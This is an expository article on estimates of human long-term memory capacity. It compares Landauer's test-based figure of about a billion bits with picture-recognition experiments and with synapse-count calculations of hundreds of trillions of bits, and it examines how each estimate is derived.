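# Human Memory Capacity: Behavioral Estimates Compared with Synapse-Based Estimates

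## Landauer's 1986 estimate of about a billion bits

Human memory capacity is the amount of information that a person's long-term memory holds, or could hold. Psychologists have estimated it by testing what people remember, and neuroscientists by counting and measuring parts of the brain. The results differ enormously, partly because the tests are used to estimate how much learned information a person has, while the brain measurements are used to estimate how much the brain could hold.

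Both kinds of estimate are measured in bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, so picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits. *Functional information* is learned information that a person can demonstrate on a test, such as by recognising a photograph seen yesterday. *Storage capacity* is the most information a physical store could hold. In the brain, the usual candidate for that store is the synapse, a connection between two neurons whose strength changes with learning. Test-based estimates of an adult's functional information are about a billion bits (10⁹). Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the bits each could hold gives hundreds of trillions of bits or more, at least a hundred thousand times as much.

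Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, published the estimate of about a billion bits in *How Much Do People Remember?* (*Cognitive Science*, 1986). Most earlier estimates were based on the brain's physical components. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, lists some of them, including the mathematician John von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits, which was actually an estimate of all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, and totals based on 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses at a few bits each. Merkle objects to such totals because many synapses can exist without all of them contributing to memory. Landauer avoided this problem by treating memory as a channel from the past to the future and measuring what went in and what came out.

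### From test scores to bits

Landauer pooled his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later the experimenters tested them, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can pick up memories too faint to recall unprompted. Because an intelligent guesser gets many such questions right without having seen the material, a second group that had not seen it often took the same test, and Landauer counted only the difference between the groups as memory. He converted that difference into bits and divided by the time people had spent studying to get an input rate in bits per second.

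Converting test scores into bits is the most debatable step. Suppose people who never saw the material score 50 percent on a true/false test, and people who studied it score 75 percent. The students may know half the answers and guess the rest, in which case they have kept half a bit per question. Or they may have a weak hunch about every question that is right three times in four, in which case the standard formula from information theory gives only 0.19 bits per question. Both models fit the same scores, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than two. That difference is tolerable because the overall estimate, in Merkle's judgement, is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Landauer thought this accurate enough for the questions he cared about, including whether the brain's units of storage are parts of molecules, synapses, whole cells or circuits of cells.

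Merkle reports that the rate was very nearly two bits per second under all the experimental conditions, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. This surprising uniformity may reflect a common limit on how fast people form lasting memories. It also makes the estimate fairly robust, since no single laboratory's procedure can have produced it.

Landauer also estimated how much information individual items take up in memory, and Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) summarise these estimates in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. He put a picture at 10 to 14 bits, assuming that memory gives each picture a random code. For words, he worked from what adults demonstrably know, without using study times. He used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and put the sound of each word at about 30 to 50 bits. A vocabulary of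 40,000 words would then take 1.2 to 2 million bits, at most a five-hundredth of a billion. If the billion-bit total is right, nearly all of it must be something other than the sounds of words.

### From seconds to a lifetime

Seventy years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 1.5 billion seconds. At two bits per second, that makes about 3 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes, if nothing is forgotten. Landauer's estimates were lower, around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

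Forgetting can account for the difference. Landauer's method sets a rate of loss against the rate of input, and a simple model shows how the two combine. Let a person take in *r* bits a year and lose a constant fraction λ of the current stock each year. After *T* years the stock is

*M(T)* = (*r*/λ)(1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

Two bits per waking second make about 42 million bits a year. A person learning at this rate would retain one billion bits after seventy years only if the loss rate λ were about 4 percent a year, which means losing half of what they learn after 17 or 18 years. This loss rate is calculated from the total, so it can't be evidence for the total, but it is plausible. The psychologist Marigold Linton wrote down two memorable events from her life every day for six years and tested herself on them. She lost the ability to retrieve 5 to 6 percent of them a year. At that rate, the formula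 gives about 750 million bits at age seventy.

Once forgetting is included, the amount stored also stops growing in proportion to age and approaches a ceiling of *r*/λ. At a loss of 4 percent a year, a 20-year-old already holds nearly 60 percent of what the same person will hold at 70. The total therefore depends much more on the two rates than on the length of life. The formula keeps the percentage loss constant for simplicity, but in many experiments forgetting slows as memories age. If that holds over decades, old material lasts longer than the formula implies.

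Landauer's estimate is sometimes misreported. One university's lecture slides on long-term memory cite the 1986 paper for a capacity of between a trillion and a quadrillion bits, a thousand to a million times his estimate. Most of that range matches estimates made by counting synapses, the method he had set out to avoid.

### Whether the rate holds outside the laboratory

The rate of two bits per second comes from people studying new material, but the lifetime total applies it to every waking second. Adults read for about two hours a day on average. If people learned at the laboratory rate for only two hours a day and retained nothing from the other fourteen, they would accumulate about 370 million bits over seventy years, before forgetting. That figure is too low, since people remember conversations, faces and routes that they never studied. But experimenters choose material that volunteers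 have not met before, and a familiar commute contains little that is new. The flat rate is therefore probably too high for ordinary days, though by less than the factor of eight in this extreme case.

Trained memorisers suggest that the rate may instead be too low. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (2025) gives the record for memorising a shuffled deck of 52 cards as two minutes in 1993 and 12.74 seconds in 2018, when Shijir-Erdene Bat-Enkh set it. A shuffled deck can be in any of 52! orders, so knowing the order takes about 226 bits. The 1993 record is thus 1.9 bits per second, coincidentally close to Landauer's rate, and the 2018 record is almost 18. Human memory can evidently take in information much faster than two bits per second, at least in bursts. However, competitors need to remember the order only for a short time, and they rely on techniques such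 as the memory palace, which replaces abstract symbols with places, people and objects that are easier to remember. The record times also exclude the long training these techniques require. The records do not show that anyone could keep up 18 bits per second all day and still remember the material years later, as using that rate in the lifetime calculation would require.

Measured bits are a lower bound on what a person retained, because a test can miss some memories and a better test can detect more of them. Someone who has studied a photograph of a kitchen may remember the colour of the kettle, but a test that only has them choose between a kitchen and a beach would not detect that memory. L. Hunter criticized the whole estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer replied in the same journal with "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive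 capacities", a title that restates his claim. On that definition, the total includes the memory of the kettle, because some test could reveal it, but excludes any trace in the brain that could never affect performance, however much physical storage it occupies.

Merkle notes that Landauer also omitted the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle and the size of working memory, the short-lived store that holds a phone number while one dials it. Working memory holds too little at a time to affect a total in the billions. Motor skill is a more serious omission because it lasts. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of how people lose practised tasks, treats bicycle riding as typical of "continuous control" tasks, for which forgetting may be negligible. Forgetting may be considerable for procedural tasks such as operating a computer. Perceptual skills can last too. Denis Cousineau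 spent about 70 sessions learning to search displays of unfamiliar objects for a target, and when he retrained 22 years later, he had kept much of the speed he had gained.

People would retain almost all the information they gain from learning skills, but Landauer's data include no rate for it. If people learn skills at the same two bits per second, ten thousand hours of practice would add 72 million bits, about 7 percent of a billion. Even several such skills would not change the estimate's order of magnitude unless motor learning were many times faster than verbal learning. That is possible, since a single movement involves many muscles, but showing it would require a measurement.

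### An inventory of what speakers know

Mollica and Piantadosi did without rates and lifetimes. They listed what an adult English speaker has learned about the language and estimated the bits in each part, in the spirit of the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough calculations. For each part they asked how uncertain a learner is before and after learning. If H[*R*] is the uncertainty in bits over the possible representations *R* before learning, and H[*R*|*D*] is what remains after the learner has met the data *D*, the amount learned is

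ΔH = H[*R*] − H[*R*|*D*].

A learner who starts with *N* equally likely possibilities and ends up certain has gained log₂ *N* bits of information. Mollica and Piantadosi's (2019) best guess for the whole language is about 12.5 million bits.

| Part of the language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds (phonemes) | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
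| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The entries for phonemes and syntax are small. Fifty phonemes at 15 bits each make 750 bits. For syntax, the researchers took 111 example sentences from a textbook, where they were chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English, and counted the ways to group each sentence's words into a branching tree. A three-word sentence allows two groupings, so knowing the right one is worth one bit. An eleven-word sentence allows 16,796, or about 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences is 697 bits, assuming they share almost no structure.

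For the sounds of words, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each, far fewer than Landauer's 30 to 50 bits. A statistical model that uses only the frequency of each speech sound needs an average of 43 bits per word. A model that uses sequences of four sounds needs 16, because English words follow patterns and much of each word is predictable from its beginning. Mollica and Piantadosi chose a slightly lower figure because the number of bits was still falling steeply as the sequences got longer. The number of bits a memory takes therefore depends on what the person already knows, and an estimate that ignores these patterns will be too high.

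The researchers ran an experiment only for word frequency. They asked 251 people recruited online which of two words was more common, and 76.6 percent of the answers were right. They modelled this as people sorting words into about four levels of frequency, or two bits per word. Their model counts every pair from the same level as an error, though a person guessing on such a pair will be right half the time. Correcting for guessing, as Landauer did, leaves about two levels, or one bit per word. One bit is also the paper's own lower bound, and using it barely changes the total.

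Word meanings make up 96 percent of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi treated meanings as regions in a space with many dimensions, where learning a word narrows its meaning from the whole space to a small region. They estimated 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension from the distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations. Their best guess uses one bit per dimension and 300 dimensions, or 300 bits per word. The number of dimensions comes from a model of word meaning that Landauer published with Susan Dumais in 1997, so the inventory is not wholly independent of his work. The upper bound uses two bits per dimension and 500 dimensions. For the lower bound, they assumed that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to the right words, which takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 14 per word.

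*How much information is in a language?*, a post on a personal website, praises the question but finds the assumptions unconvincing. That criticism is fair for word meanings, since there is no agreed theory of what a meaning contains. Vocabulary size is better established. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated from a large online experiment that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 lemmas (roughly, dictionary headwords) and 4,200 multiword expressions whose meaning does not follow from their parts. They add that a person may know only that some of these words exist. For those words, 300 bits of meaning is surely too high an estimate.

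Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits is a little over one percent of Landauer's billion. Spread over the 18 years they allow for learning a language, it comes to about 1,900 bits a day, whereas two bits per second would add about 115,000. The inventory is therefore compatible with Landauer's total but only weakly supports it. It omits much of language, including which words tend to follow which, how to take a hint, and how particular people talk. It also omits all other knowledge, from the layout of one's home town to the faces of one's colleagues, which nobody has added up in the same way.

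The estimates for language also disagree with each other. Mollica and Piantadosi describe their result as of the same order as Landauer's 1986 figure for language. But Westbury (2015) recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer used a new method to estimate a person's knowledge of words at 4 × 10⁸ bits. This is weak evidence, since Westbury is recalling a talk and says he has forgotten how the method worked. Taken at face value, the figure means about 10,000 bits for each of 40,000 words, compared with a little over 300 in Mollica and Piantadosi's inventory. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a word's meaning, since most of what a person knows about dogs could count as either the meaning of "dog" or knowledge of the world.

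## Picture-memory experiments by Standing and by Brady and colleagues

Pictures avoid part of this difficulty. An experimenter can show people thousands of photographs they have never seen before and count how many they recognise, without having to decide what a photograph means. The usual method is a forced-choice recognition test, in which the person sees a picture they studied and a new one (the *foil*) and picks the one they saw before. Someone who only guesses will be right 50 percent of the time on average.

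### Standing's 10,000 photographs

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) measured how the number of pictures people remember grows with the number they study. He assembled 11,000 slides, most of which resembled competent snapshots, and showed each group of five students between 20 and 10,000 of them. The slides were chosen at random, and each was shown once for five seconds. Most groups took a memory test two days later. The group with 10,000 slides saw 2,000 a day for five days and took the test straight after the last session, so that an average of two days had passed since they saw each picture.

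The five participants who saw 10,000 pictures chose wrongly on an average of 27.2 out of 160 test pairs, so they were right 83 percent of the time. Guesses are right as often as wrong, so 27.2 errors imply about 27.2 correct guesses. That leaves 105.6 pairs, or 66 percent, on which participants knew the answer. If the same share applies to all 10,000 pictures, they retained 6,600. The spread among participants gives this estimate a standard error of about 340 pictures.

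Later accounts don't always match Standing's paper. Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, describe a three-day study whose participants were still more than 90 percent correct after a week. Standing's participants studied for five days and scored 83 percent.

Standing made the same correction for every group, including some that studied words or unusually vivid pictures. (A dog counted as ordinary, a dog with a pipe in its mouth as vivid.)

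| Items shown | Ordinary pictures retained | Vivid pictures retained | Words retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 96 | 70 |
| 400 | 286 | 381 | 234 |
| 1,000 | 770 | 880 | 615 |
| 4,000 | 2,490 | not tested | not tested |
| 10,000 | 6,600 | not tested | not tested |

On logarithmic scales, each column lies close to a straight line, so the number retained, *M*, follows a power law in the number shown, *S*. For ordinary pictures, *M* ≈ 1.2 × *S*^0.93. The exponent is 0.97 for vivid pictures and 0.92 for words.

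An exponent of 1 would mean that people retained the same fraction however many pictures they saw. With an exponent of 0.93, the fraction shrinks by about 15 percent with each tenfold increase in pictures, but the number retained keeps growing. The line did not flatten, as it would have if memory had been filling up and newly shown pictures had stopped adding to the total. On the fitted curve, people would still retain about 59 of the next 100 pictures after seeing 10,000.

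This doesn't rule out a ceiling beyond the tested range. A store with room for a million pictures would be less than 1 percent full after Standing's experiment, and the results would look the same as for an unlimited store. Standing extrapolated the line for vivid pictures to a million and got 731,400 retained, but he had tested no more than 1,000 vivid pictures. At 2,000 a day, showing someone a million would take 500 days. Woodman and Polyn still see no apparent limit to visual long-term memory. The evidence is better for a limit on how fast pictures enter long-term memory. Fukuda and Vogel (2019), in *Visual short-term memory capacity predicts the "bandwidth" of visual long-term memory encoding*, found that people who can hold more in visual short-term memory also get more into long-term memory.

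The averages also don't show how widely people differ. One participant, whom Standing tested separately, retained only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures, a third of the usual number.

### Harder foils

Standing drew his foils at random from the same collection as the studied pictures, so a foil usually showed something quite different. His participants may therefore have remembered little more than the subject of each picture.

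Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, tested how much detail people remember about objects. They showed 14 adults 2,500 objects, each from a different category, for three seconds apiece over 5.5 hours. They asked the participants to remember the details but did not tell them which objects the test would include or what foils it would use. The test began ten minutes after the last object and had 100 pairs with each kind of foil.

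| Foil | Correct | Known, after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| An object from a new category | 92.5% | 85% |
| A different object from the same category | 87.6% | 75% |
| The same object in another state or pose | 87.2% | 74% |

Someone who remembered only an object's category would score 50 percent against a foil from the same category. Even someone who remembered the exact object, but not its state, would have to guess when the foil showed that object in another state. The participants therefore retained some visual detail of roughly three-quarters of the objects, which Standing could not have shown with the foils he used.

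Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2011), in *A review of visual memory capacity*, report nearly identical memory performance for whole scenes and for single objects on a white background. They also describe an experiment with 2,800 objects in which people saw up to 16 objects from the same category. Each doubling of the number of objects per category lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and people were still 84 percent correct with 16.

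Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, repeated Brady and colleagues' experiment with fewer objects (910) but found less detailed memory. In the forced-choice test, people scored 88 percent against foils from a new category and 75 and 73 percent against the two kinds of similar foil, a relative drop of 14 to 17 percent. The same people also took an old/new test, in which they saw one picture at a time and said whether it was old. There the relative drop was 32 to 38 percent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that forced choice lets people pick the right picture because the foil feels new, even if their memory of the studied one is vague. This weakens the case that people store highly detailed images. It matters less for an estimate in bits, since a vague feeling that reliably leads to the right answer is still functional information.

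### Landauer's code-length formula

Brady and colleagues converted their scores into bits using a model from Landauer's 1986 paper. In this model, every picture has a random code *b* bits long, regardless of what the picture looks like, and memory stores the codes of the *n* studied pictures.

There are 2^*b* possible codes. A foil's code therefore differs from that of any one studied picture with probability 1 − 2^(−*b*), and from all *n* of them with probability (1 − 2^(−*b*))^*n*. In that case the person recognises the foil as new and answers correctly. Otherwise the foil seems just as familiar as the studied picture, and the person guesses and is right half the time. The proportion correct is

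*p* = ½ + ½(1 − 2^(−*b*))^*n*,

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = −log₂[1 − (2*p* − 1)^(1/*n*)].

For Brady and colleagues' 2,500 objects and *p* = 0.92, 2*p* − 1 is 0.84. The expression in square brackets is about one in 14,300, so the code length is 13.8 bits. For Standing's 10,000 pictures and *p* = 0.83, the expression is about one in 24,100, and the code length is 14.6 bits.

For the harder foils, Brady and colleagues assumed that extra bits follow the category code. Participants had studied only one object from each tested category, so *n* is 1, and a score of 87.5 percent requires −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits. They added 2 bits for distinguishing objects of the same category and 2 for distinguishing states, for a total of 17.8 bits.

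The four extra bits multiply the number of possible codes by 16, from about 14,000 to 228,000, which Brady and colleagues describe as an increase of an order of magnitude. The information per object rises only from 13.8 to 17.8 bits, a factor of 1.3. The four-bit figure also assumes that the two kinds of detail don't overlap. Brady and colleagues calculate a total of 16.8 bits if half the information is shared, and they warn that asking more questions about each object would inflate the estimate. The same model gives a total of 13.6 bits when applied to Cunningham and colleagues' scores.

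### Does memory use such codes?

If the model described a fixed property of memory, experiments of different sizes should give the same code length. Brady and colleagues cite Landauer's calculations of 10.0 bits for 20 pictures at 99 percent correct and 10.2 bits for 400 pictures at 86 percent as support. But Standing's largest group, which studied 10,000 pictures and was 83 percent correct, does not fit. Ten bits allow only 1,024 different codes, so after 10,000 pictures nearly every foil would match some studied picture and people could only guess.

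The estimate grows because, for large *n*, the formula is almost exactly log₂ *n* plus a term that depends only on accuracy. Of Standing's 14.6 bits, 13.3 come from the number of pictures he showed. Doubling that number at the same accuracy would add one bit per picture.

Comparisons between groups of people can mislead for the same reason. Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017), in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, showed four- and six-year-olds about a hundred pictures of objects without asking the children to remember them. The children were 96.5 percent correct against foils from a new category and at least 86 percent correct against the harder ones. By the formula, 96.5 percent corresponds to 10.4 bits per picture, compared with 13.8 for adults, but the same accuracy with 2,500 pictures would have given 15.1. The children's figure is lower because they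 saw fewer pictures, so it is not evidence that they remember less about each one.

Another of Standing's experiments counts against Landauer's model. Standing's guessing correction assumes that errors come from forgotten pictures, whereas Landauer's model assumes that they come from foils that happen to match a stored code. These accounts predict different results when a test has many foils. After studying 100 pictures, people were 95 percent correct with one foil, so in Landauer's model 10 percent of foils must match. A test with 31 foils would then contain about three false matches on average, and accuracy should fall to about 30 percent. When Standing gave four participants such a test, they were 92 percent correct. The figure is rough with so few people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Forgetting explains these results much better than false matches do.

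Brady and colleagues do not claim that the brain uses these codes. They call the bits "content-independent memory addresses" and note that remembering 80 percent of 100 coloured letters would give the same code length as remembering 80 percent of 100 natural scenes. But content strongly affects human memory. Their 2011 review describes an experiment in which people who recognised the face in an ambiguous black-and-white image remembered that image better than people who did not. A Psychonomic Society article on experiments by Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski gives their conclusion in its title, *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful*.

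### How small the store could be

Even if memory did use random codes, it would not need 13.8 bits per object to pass the test. It could use the equivalent of a sheet with 14,300 boxes, one for each possible code. Studying an object would put a tick in the box for its code, and a picture at the test would be recognized if its box had a tick. The sheet would give the same answers as a list of 2,500 codes, but it takes only 14,300 bits, or 5.7 per object, while the list takes 34,500. The list is longer because it also records which code came from which object, information the test does not require.

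Carter and colleagues (1978), in *Exact and Approximate Membership Testers*, posed the problem of how much further such a store can shrink when it must accept every member of a set but may wrongly accept a small fraction ε of everything else. The minimum is *n* log₂(1/ε) bits for a set of *n* items drawn from a very large number of possibilities.

*Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou, 2025) gives a short argument for this bound. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob which *n* pictures she studied, out of *U* possible pictures. Naming each one takes log₂ *U* bits. If she first sends him her store, Bob can discard every picture it rejects, which leaves about ε*U* candidates. Naming each picture now takes log₂(1/ε) fewer bits. But the whole message, including the store, can't be shorter, because it conveys the same information. The store must therefore hold at least log₂(1/ε)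 bits per picture.

Neither paper applies the bound to human memory, so these figures are a new calculation. Suppose people accept every studied picture and wrongly accept a fraction ε of foils. In a forced-choice test, they will guess on those foils and be wrong half the time, so the error rate is ε/2. The 8 percent error rate in Brady and colleagues' easiest condition gives an ε of 0.16 and a minimum of 2.6 bits per object. Standing's 17 percent error rate gives an ε of 0.34 and a minimum of 1.6 bits.

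People also fail to recognise some pictures they have studied. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, extend the bound to such stores. If the store accepts a fraction *h* of studied items and *f* of new ones, the minimum per item is

*h* log₂(*h*/*f*) + (1 − *h*) log₂[(1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)].

In Cunningham and colleagues' old/new test, people judged 60 percent of the studied objects and 8 percent of objects from new categories to be old. The formula gives 1.2 bits per object.

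The harder foils do not raise the minimum. A store could reduce each exact image to a short arbitrary code, as a checksum does with a computer file. It would then tell two similar teacups apart as easily as a teacup and a tractor, so 2.6 bits per object would be enough for all three of Brady and colleagues' conditions. Human memory evidently doesn't work like this, because people make more mistakes when the foil is similar. The minimum is 2.6 bits per object, but the actual amount stored could be far higher.

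| Experiment and method | Bits per picture | Total bits | Bits per second of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, random codes | 14.6 | 146,000 | 2.9 |
| Standing, minimum store | 1.6 | 15,600 | 0.3 |
| Brady and colleagues, random codes, category only | 13.8 | 34,500 | 4.6 |
| Brady and colleagues, random codes with detail | 17.8 | 44,500 | 5.9 |
| Brady and colleagues, minimum store | 2.6 | 6,600 | 0.9 |

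With random codes, the rates from both experiments are within a factor of three of Landauer's two bits per second. This is weak support for his rate, since the conversion is also his. With the minimum store, the rates are two to six times lower than his, and a lifetime total based on them would be well below a billion bits. The choice of conversion changes the estimated rate by a factor of five to nine, much more than the difference between easy and hard foils does.

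### Memories that the tests may miss

People probably store more than the minimum needed to recognize a picture, because they can describe pictures they saw earlier without seeing them again. A store that could only accept or reject a presented picture would not allow this. Standing also tested recall, and his participants remembered more of the pictures they had studied than of the words.

People may also store details without knowing it. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017) showed students a rapid stream of objects with a word printed over each one. Each object appeared twice, for half a second at a time. The students watched for repeated words and were not told that they would be tested on the objects. Earlier experiments with such streams had used old/new tests and found no memory of whatever people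 had ignored, which was usually the words. Kuhbandner and colleagues used a forced-choice test instead. After correction for guessing, the students recognised 47.5 percent of the objects against foils from a new category, 24.8 percent against foils from the same category and 20.0 percent against the same object in another state.

For objects first tested a day later, the figures were 20.5, 8.3 and 13.5 percent. The students called 94.5 percent of those answers guesses, but the guesses were right more often than chance. Counting only confident memories would have missed nearly all of this information.

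Kuhbandner and colleagues conclude that people store "detailed copies" of what they see, but a rate of 8 to 14 percent after a day falls far short of that. The objects were also in the centre of view, and an earlier experiment found no memory for unattended objects away from the centre. A recognition rate of 20.5 percent requires a minimum of only about a third of a bit per object. Unnoticed memories could still add up over a lifetime, since people look at far more things than they study.

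## Estimates from the number and size of synapses

Estimates based on brain measurements do not depend on tests, which can miss memories. Multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 4.7 bits each gives a raw capacity of 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. This is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits.

### How many synapses

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in the human brain by counting them in small samples and scaling up. Yong Tang and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, took random samples from the brains of five young men, counted the synapses under an electron microscope and multiplied their density by the volume of the cortex. The average was 1.64 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, use a density of 5 × 10¹¹ synapses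 per cubic centimetre for mammalian cortex in general. At that density, a human cortex of about 500 cubic centimetres would have 2.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

The other method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and gives a much wider range. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) considers cases from 30 to 138 billion neurons and from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of 3 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁵ synapses.

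High totals often come from applying the number of synapses per cortical neuron to the whole brain. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025), for example, multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get about 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, then by 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. But about 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are granule cells that receive only about four main inputs each. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and 7,000 synapses on each would make 1.1 × 10¹⁴, close to the count from samples. For the cortex, 10¹⁴ synapses is therefore a reasonable round number, if slightly low, and 10¹⁵ is probably too high.

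### How precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength

A synapse with 16 distinguishable strengths could store four bits. The number of distinguishable strengths depends on how precisely the brain sets them. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used a natural experiment to measure this precision.

Most excitatory synapses sit on *spines*, small bulbs on a neuron's *dendrites*, the branches that receive signals. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads. Occasionally the same *axon*, the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signals, forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses then receive the same signals and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving neuron. If experience sets their strength, they should end up the same size, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

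Bartol and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block from area CA1 of a rat hippocampus. The block contained 287 complete spines. They found ten pairs of spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite, and added seven from two other rats. The paired spine heads were nearly the same size, with a median *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, it was 0.39.

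Spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60. To find how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, the researchers spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring ones apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size is then about 17 percent larger than the one before, and the number of sizes is

ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

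The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block using 288 spine heads and only the ten pairs from that block. They sorted the spines by size and divided them into bins, each as wide as the difference within a typical pair. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. A synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the entropy to 4.1 bits.

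The newer method is less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one unusually large spine head from an older data set raises its count of sizes only from 24 to 25. The earlier method's count rises from 26 to 39 when it covers that spine and all the others in the block. That increase adds only 0.6 bits, because doubling the number of sizes adds one bit.

### Problems with the 4.7-bit figure

Both methods count some random variation as information. Samavat and colleagues report a coefficient of variation of 0.12 for the ten pairs, which means the two spines in a typical pair differ by about 17 percent of their average size. The bins are about as wide as this difference, so two synapses with the same history will usually land in different bins, and part of the 4.1 bits reflects chance.

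A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose that sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the 60-fold range, and that chance adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 12 percent. A synapse's size then carries

log₂[ln 60 / (0.12 × √(2πe))] ≈ 3.0 bits

about its history. The true figure could be higher if some of the difference within pairs comes from measurement error, or if paired synapses do not share exactly the same history. Bartol and colleagues regard 4.7 bits as a minimum because better measurements might reveal greater precision.

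The precision also differs between brain regions. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the first method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus. On the unstimulated side of the brain, they found only 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. On the other side, half an hour after electrical stimulation to induce long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of synapses), they found 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, which uses Samavat's method, reports lower figures for the same region: 2 bits without stimulation, 3 bits half an hour after it and 2.7 bits after two hours.

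The dentate gyrus results also raise a problem for the method, because without stimulation the paired synapses had a coefficient of variation of 0.46, the same as pairs chosen at random. If a shared history does not make two synapses more alike, that history cannot be inferred from their sizes, and the 2.7 bits may not be stored information. However, the study had only ten pairs and could have missed a modest similarity.

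The closest equivalent for human tissue is Karbowski and Urban's study, which covers several mammals and includes thousands of spines from the human cingulate cortex. They calculated the entropy of spine sizes rather than using pairs, and set the resolution by the estimated random fluctuation in the number of actin molecules, which give a spine its shape. Spine volumes and surface areas held 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Changing the assumed resolution by half changes the entropy by up to 40 percent. Karbowski and Urban estimate that the cortex can hold 1 to 1.5 × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, or 63 to 94 terabytes in 500 cubic centimetres. This is more than the 59 terabytes above because their higher number of synapses outweighs their lower figure per synapse.

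Size is also an imperfect measure of strength. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites experiments in which synapses switched between two strengths, which would allow each synapse to store only one bit. Even if the brain sets a synapse's strength precisely, it cannot read that strength precisely from a single signal, because synapses often fail to transmit. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that transmits one signal in ten would need about 1,300 signals to average out this randomness to the precision they measured, which would take about 22 minutes at one signal per second. Recognising a photograph takes much less time, though the brain can also average over many synapses at once.

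These problems could reduce the bits per synapse by a factor of two or three, or by almost five if synapses have only two strengths. The choice between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses changes the total by a factor of ten, which is more than any of these problems does.

### The petabyte claim

The best-known synapse-based figure comes from the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), a press release about Bartol and colleagues' paper. In it, Terrence Sejnowski, a senior author of the paper, puts the brain's capacity at "at least a petabyte". The release includes no synapse count or calculation, and the paper gives no total for the brain. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Storing that many bits at 4.7 per synapse would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, about ten times Tang and colleagues' estimate for the cortex.

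The "10 times" in the title is also misleading. The researchers found about ten times as many sizes as earlier work had assumed, but storage grows with the logarithm of the number of sizes. According to the release, earlier estimates were one to two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is 2.4 to 4.7 times as much.

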